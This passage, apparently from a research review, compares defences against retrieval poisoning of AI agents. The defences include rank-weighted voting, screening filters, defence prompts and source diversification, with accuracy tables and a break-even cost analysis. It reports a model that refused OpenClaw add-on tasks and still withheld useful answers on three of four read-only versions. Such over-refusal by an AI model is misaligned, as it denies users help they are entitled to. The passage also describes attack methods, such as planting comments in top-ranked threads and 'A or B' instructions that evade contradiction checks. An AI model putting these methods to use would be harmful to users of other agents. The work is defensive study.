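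A contradiction checker has nothing to detect when a planted comment recommends an invented restaurant, because the comment does not contradict a page that praises a real one. Shen and colleagues found a similar gap when they planted instructions telling the model to answer "A or B", where A was correct and B was false. The checker rarely treated "A or B" as contradicting "A". With the instructions in the top result, the malicious page passed the filter for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall further, because the model often chose A. That would not help with restaurants, because the model can recommend both.

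RobustRAG would probably drop any restaurant that only one page mentions, whether invented or real. No one has shown that either defence works against the attack by Zhang and colleagues, in which the planted text adds a product to an otherwise unchanged report.

### Weighting pages by reliability

An agent could also give more weight to sources that seem more reliable. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes RAGRank, a system that considers a source's authority when deciding what to retrieve. Shen and colleagues use search rank as a sign of reliability in a second version of their system. It retrieves 50 pages and gives each one 0.9 times the weight of the page ranked above it. It then draws 20 random pairs of pages, favouring pages with more weight. It generates an answer from each pair and looks for the largest set of answers that don't contradict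 each other.

In tests with Mistral 7B on news questions, the protection depended on where the false page ranked.

| | No attack | False page ranked 50th | False page ranked 25th | False page ranked 1st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 67% | 8% | 28% | 51% |
| Weighted ReliabilityRAG | 72% | 72% | 69% | 66% |

Shen and colleagues accept weaker protection for top-ranked results because search engines have spent two decades making it hard for manipulative pages to rank highly. This is a good argument when an attacker builds a new page, but it does not apply when the attacker adds a comment to a thread that already ranks first, since the comment inherits the thread's position. Weighting by rank therefore protects least against corruption of the most heavily used pages.

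Steeper weights make this worse because they restore the concentration that diversification was meant to reduce. The table gives calculated results for 50 pages.

| Weight of each page relative to the one above | Top page's share of the weight | Effective number of pages | Random pairs that include the top page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all equal) | 2% | 50 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3 | 75% |

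With a factor of 0.5, whoever controls the top page can influence three-quarters of the answers the system compares, even though the system still retrieves 50 pages. Shen and colleagues found in tests that smaller factors weakened protection against attacks on top-ranked pages but strengthened it against attacks on lower-ranked pages.

If many agents use the same reliability scores, their sources also overlap more. Two agents that each draw one page from the same 50 would draw the same page 2% of the time if all pages had equal weights, 5% with a factor of 0.9 and 33% with a factor of 0.5.

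#### Deciding which sources are reliable

A model's own judgement may be a poor basis for the weights. Zhan and colleagues gave models matching claims in cautious and confident language. The models misjudged 14.5% of true claims in cautious language, such as "results suggest", and 6.8% of those in confident language. They misjudged false claims about as often in either style (43.1% cautious, 45.7% confident). A model that judges reliability this way would penalize careful scientific writing without getting much better at spotting falsehoods.

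An operator with a small, fixed collection can write a list of approved documents instead. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested this on a system that answers questions about building regulations. The system gave every approved document the same trust score and ranked planted text below the cutoff. Clean accuracy did not change with one retrieval method but fell by 32 points with another. A further defence, applied while the model wrote its answer, lowered accuracy by 58 to 74 points. Such a list would also be much harder to maintain for a web agent, because nobody can approve every useful page in advance.

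### Screening retrieved text

A screen checks retrieved pages and removes the suspicious ones, so the agent can keep reading from a wide range of sites. Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost of having a language model check every search snippet.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra model calls per question, user-generated pages only | 2.1 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Extra model calls per question, all pages | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |

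Checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and checking everything would add 33% to 61%. The team did not measure how many planted passages the model would catch. A smaller, specially trained classifier would need less computation to run, but it would have to be trained on labelled examples of planted and genuine comments, and any mistake could remove a real person's advice.

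Zhang and colleagues tested automatic checks that need little computing power, and these failed. One common method flags text that a language model predicts poorly, because earlier attacks often used garbled strings of words. The team compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones of similar length. The planted text was slightly easier to predict, so the usual filter would have removed the wrong snippets. Even with the filter reversed, the three versions they tried would have ranked a planted snippet as more suspicious than a genuine one only 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

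They also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. A manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other. This is a lenient comparison, since two reports on the same question should be alike. But an operator would not normally have a clean report for comparison, and the attack changed only a sentence or two.

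#### How screening interacts with wider reading

Some screens work better when an agent retrieves more documents. *TRIS* (2026) tested one that kept attack success at or below 10% with up to five planted documents, compared with 66% without the screen. But when the system retrieved only five documents, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time despite the screen, compared with 3% or 4% when it retrieved ten or more. The planted documents probably filled most of the first five places, leaving too few genuine ones for comparison.

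Another detector became almost unusable as *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) added genuine documents while keeping the number of planted ones at five.

| Documents retrieved | Planted documents detected | False-positive rate | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 13% | 3.8 seconds |
| 10 | 99% | 58% | 10.1 seconds |
| 20 | 99% | 85% | 50.0 seconds |

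With 20 documents, the detector found nearly all the planted text but also flagged most of the genuine text. An agent that used it would lose most of the benefit of reading widely.

#### Telling the model to be careful

Operators can also instruct the model to check its sources. Chen and colleagues used an added prompt to tell the agent to examine sources critically, compare them with each other and look for hidden instructions. They based the prompt on guidance from OWASP, an organization that publishes software security advice.

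| Model | Attack success, no defence | With the defence prompt | With OpenClaw's default setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models but left Gemini with most of its vulnerability. The agent program OpenClaw helped two models but made Gemini slightly more vulnerable overall. It raised the success rate of attacks on Gemini by 31.8 percentage points when pages imitated an official institution. Operators therefore have to test a defence with the model and agent program it will protect.

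Too much suspicion can also make an agent less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused to help with OpenClaw add-ons. Chen and colleagues changed four of those tasks so that the add-on would only read information, such as flight prices, instead of making bookings. Claude then stopped dismissing OpenClaw as fake or unsafe, but it still withheld a useful answer in three of the four cases.

### Varying sources between agents

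The defences so far protect each agent separately. An operator could also give different agents different search engines or sets of sites, so that one corrupted source reaches fewer of them. A direct test would be to corrupt one source and count how many agents fail together, first when they all share a search engine and then when they use several. The experiments described here come close to this test but do not measure how many agents fail together.

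*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) varied the number of databases available to a single system. Adding a clean database made the attack less successful because genuine evidence competed with the false claims, but poisoning two databases made it more successful than any other change in the experiment did.

Liu and colleagues' tests of commercial platforms offer indirect evidence about whole populations of agents. The ten platforms differed widely in their sources, but most still cited the planted articles about an invented concept. This variety may have forced the researchers to post more than one article, but posting more takes little effort. Varied sources might protect agents better on subjects with plenty of competing pages, such as programmers' jobs, where far fewer platforms cited the planted articles.

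### Why accuracy can fall as an agent reads more

To use more sources, an agent has to read further down the search results, where pages are usually less relevant and can distract the model from better ones. When Shen and colleagues gave an ordinary system 50 pages instead of ten, its score fell in six of nine combinations of model and task. On average, the score fell by only about 1.5 points, but individual results ranged from a gain of 4.6 points to a loss of six.

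Better ways of combining pages can avoid this loss. With GPT-4o-mini and 50 pages, the weighted version of ReliabilityRAG scored 77% on news questions, 68.6% on search questions and 81.3 on biographies. An ordinary system with the same pages scored 71%, 65.4% and 81.2. Xiang and colleagues found that extra pages also improved RobustRAG's clean and certified accuracy, though the gains shrank after about ten passages.

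A vote can also discard a correct answer that only one source contains. In RobustRAG, if six or more passages produce an answer, the threshold for keeping a keyword is above 1, so the program discards any keyword that appears in only one of them. It treats a recall notice that appears only on the manufacturer's website the same way as a planted claim that appears only on a forum.

*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* measured a related effect in its detector, which looks for groups of suspiciously similar passages. On ordinary search questions without an attack, 80% of the questions on which the detector reduced accuracy depended on a single source of evidence. The detector had flagged all the passages that supported the correct answer as one group. Near-identical copies accounted for only 1% of these cases, so removing duplicates first would not have solved the problem.

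### When a defence is worth its cost

A defence reduces accuracy on every question, but helps only on those that someone attacks. Let c be the clean accuracy it costs, in percentage points. Let d be the damage it prevents, which is the drop in accuracy that an attack causes without the defence minus the drop it causes with the defence. If attacks affect a share p of questions, then:

average gain in accuracy = p × d − c

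If a defence lowers accuracy by c points when there is no attack and reduces the damage from an attack by d points, it improves average accuracy when attacks affect more than c ÷ d of questions. For example, an attack on news questions lowered the ordinary system's accuracy from 77% to 45%, a drop of 32 points, and RobustRAG's from 71% to 67%, a drop of four points. RobustRAG was therefore six points less accurate without the attack but reduced the damage by 28 points, so it improves average accuracy if attacks affect more than 6 ÷ 28, or 21%, of questions.

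The table shows this calculation for the GPT-4o-mini results. Here, a question counts as attacked if its top search result contains a false claim.

| Task | Defence | Clean accuracy lost (c) | Damage prevented (d) | Break-even share of attacked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | RobustRAG | 6.0 | 28.0 | 21% |
| News questions | ReliabilityRAG | 1.0 | 26.0 | 4% |
| Search questions | RobustRAG | 6.2 | 5.6 | never worthwhile |
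| Search questions | ReliabilityRAG | 0.6 | 6.2 | 10% |
| Biographies | RobustRAG | 19.8 | 5.5 | never worthwhile |
| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 0.9 | 5.0 | 18% |

Small errors in c can change the break-even share a lot. The news test had only 100 questions, so ReliabilityRAG's one-point loss in accuracy amounts to a single question. If it had got two more wrong without an attack, its break-even share would be 11% instead of 4%.

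The same uncertainty affects the case for blocking user-generated sites. Suppose a planted recommendation lowers a report's score by two points on the five-point quality scale. The attack on Co-STORM affected 30.7% of reports, so blocking prevents an average loss of about 0.61 points on the subjects under attack. Blocking lowered measured quality by 0.04 points, so it is worthwhile if attackers target more than 7% of questions. If the true reduction is ten times as large, which the quality score might not reveal, blocking is worthwhile only if they target more than 65%.

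Varying the search engine can lower average accuracy even when attacks are common. Suppose agents are right 80% of the time with the best engine and 70% with another, and an attack on the best engine lowers its agents' accuracy by 20 points. Dividing the agents equally between the two engines lowers accuracy by five points when there is no attack, but reduces the loss from an attack from 20 points to ten. The split therefore raises average accuracy only if attacks affect more than half of all questions.

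Defences become worthwhile at lower attack rates if errors do more harm when they coincide. If each error caused by an attack does w times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to c ÷ (w × d). With w = 10, varying the search engine becomes worthwhile once attacks affect 5% of questions, and RobustRAG becomes worthwhile on search questions at about 11%. A defence could therefore make sense for agents that trade stocks even if it doesn't for agents that recommend restaurants.

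These experiments do not measure how many real questions attackers affect, and the share probably varies greatly by subject. In the simulated attack on supplement questions by Zhang and colleagues, the planted text reached the agent for 21.5% of questions. If attacks were that common, ReliabilityRAG would be worthwhile on all three tasks in the table, assuming it worked as well on recommendations. If attacks affected 1% of questions, it would not be worthwhile on any of the three tasks. An operator could switch on such a defence only for subjects that attract manipulation, and avoid losing accuracy on the rest.
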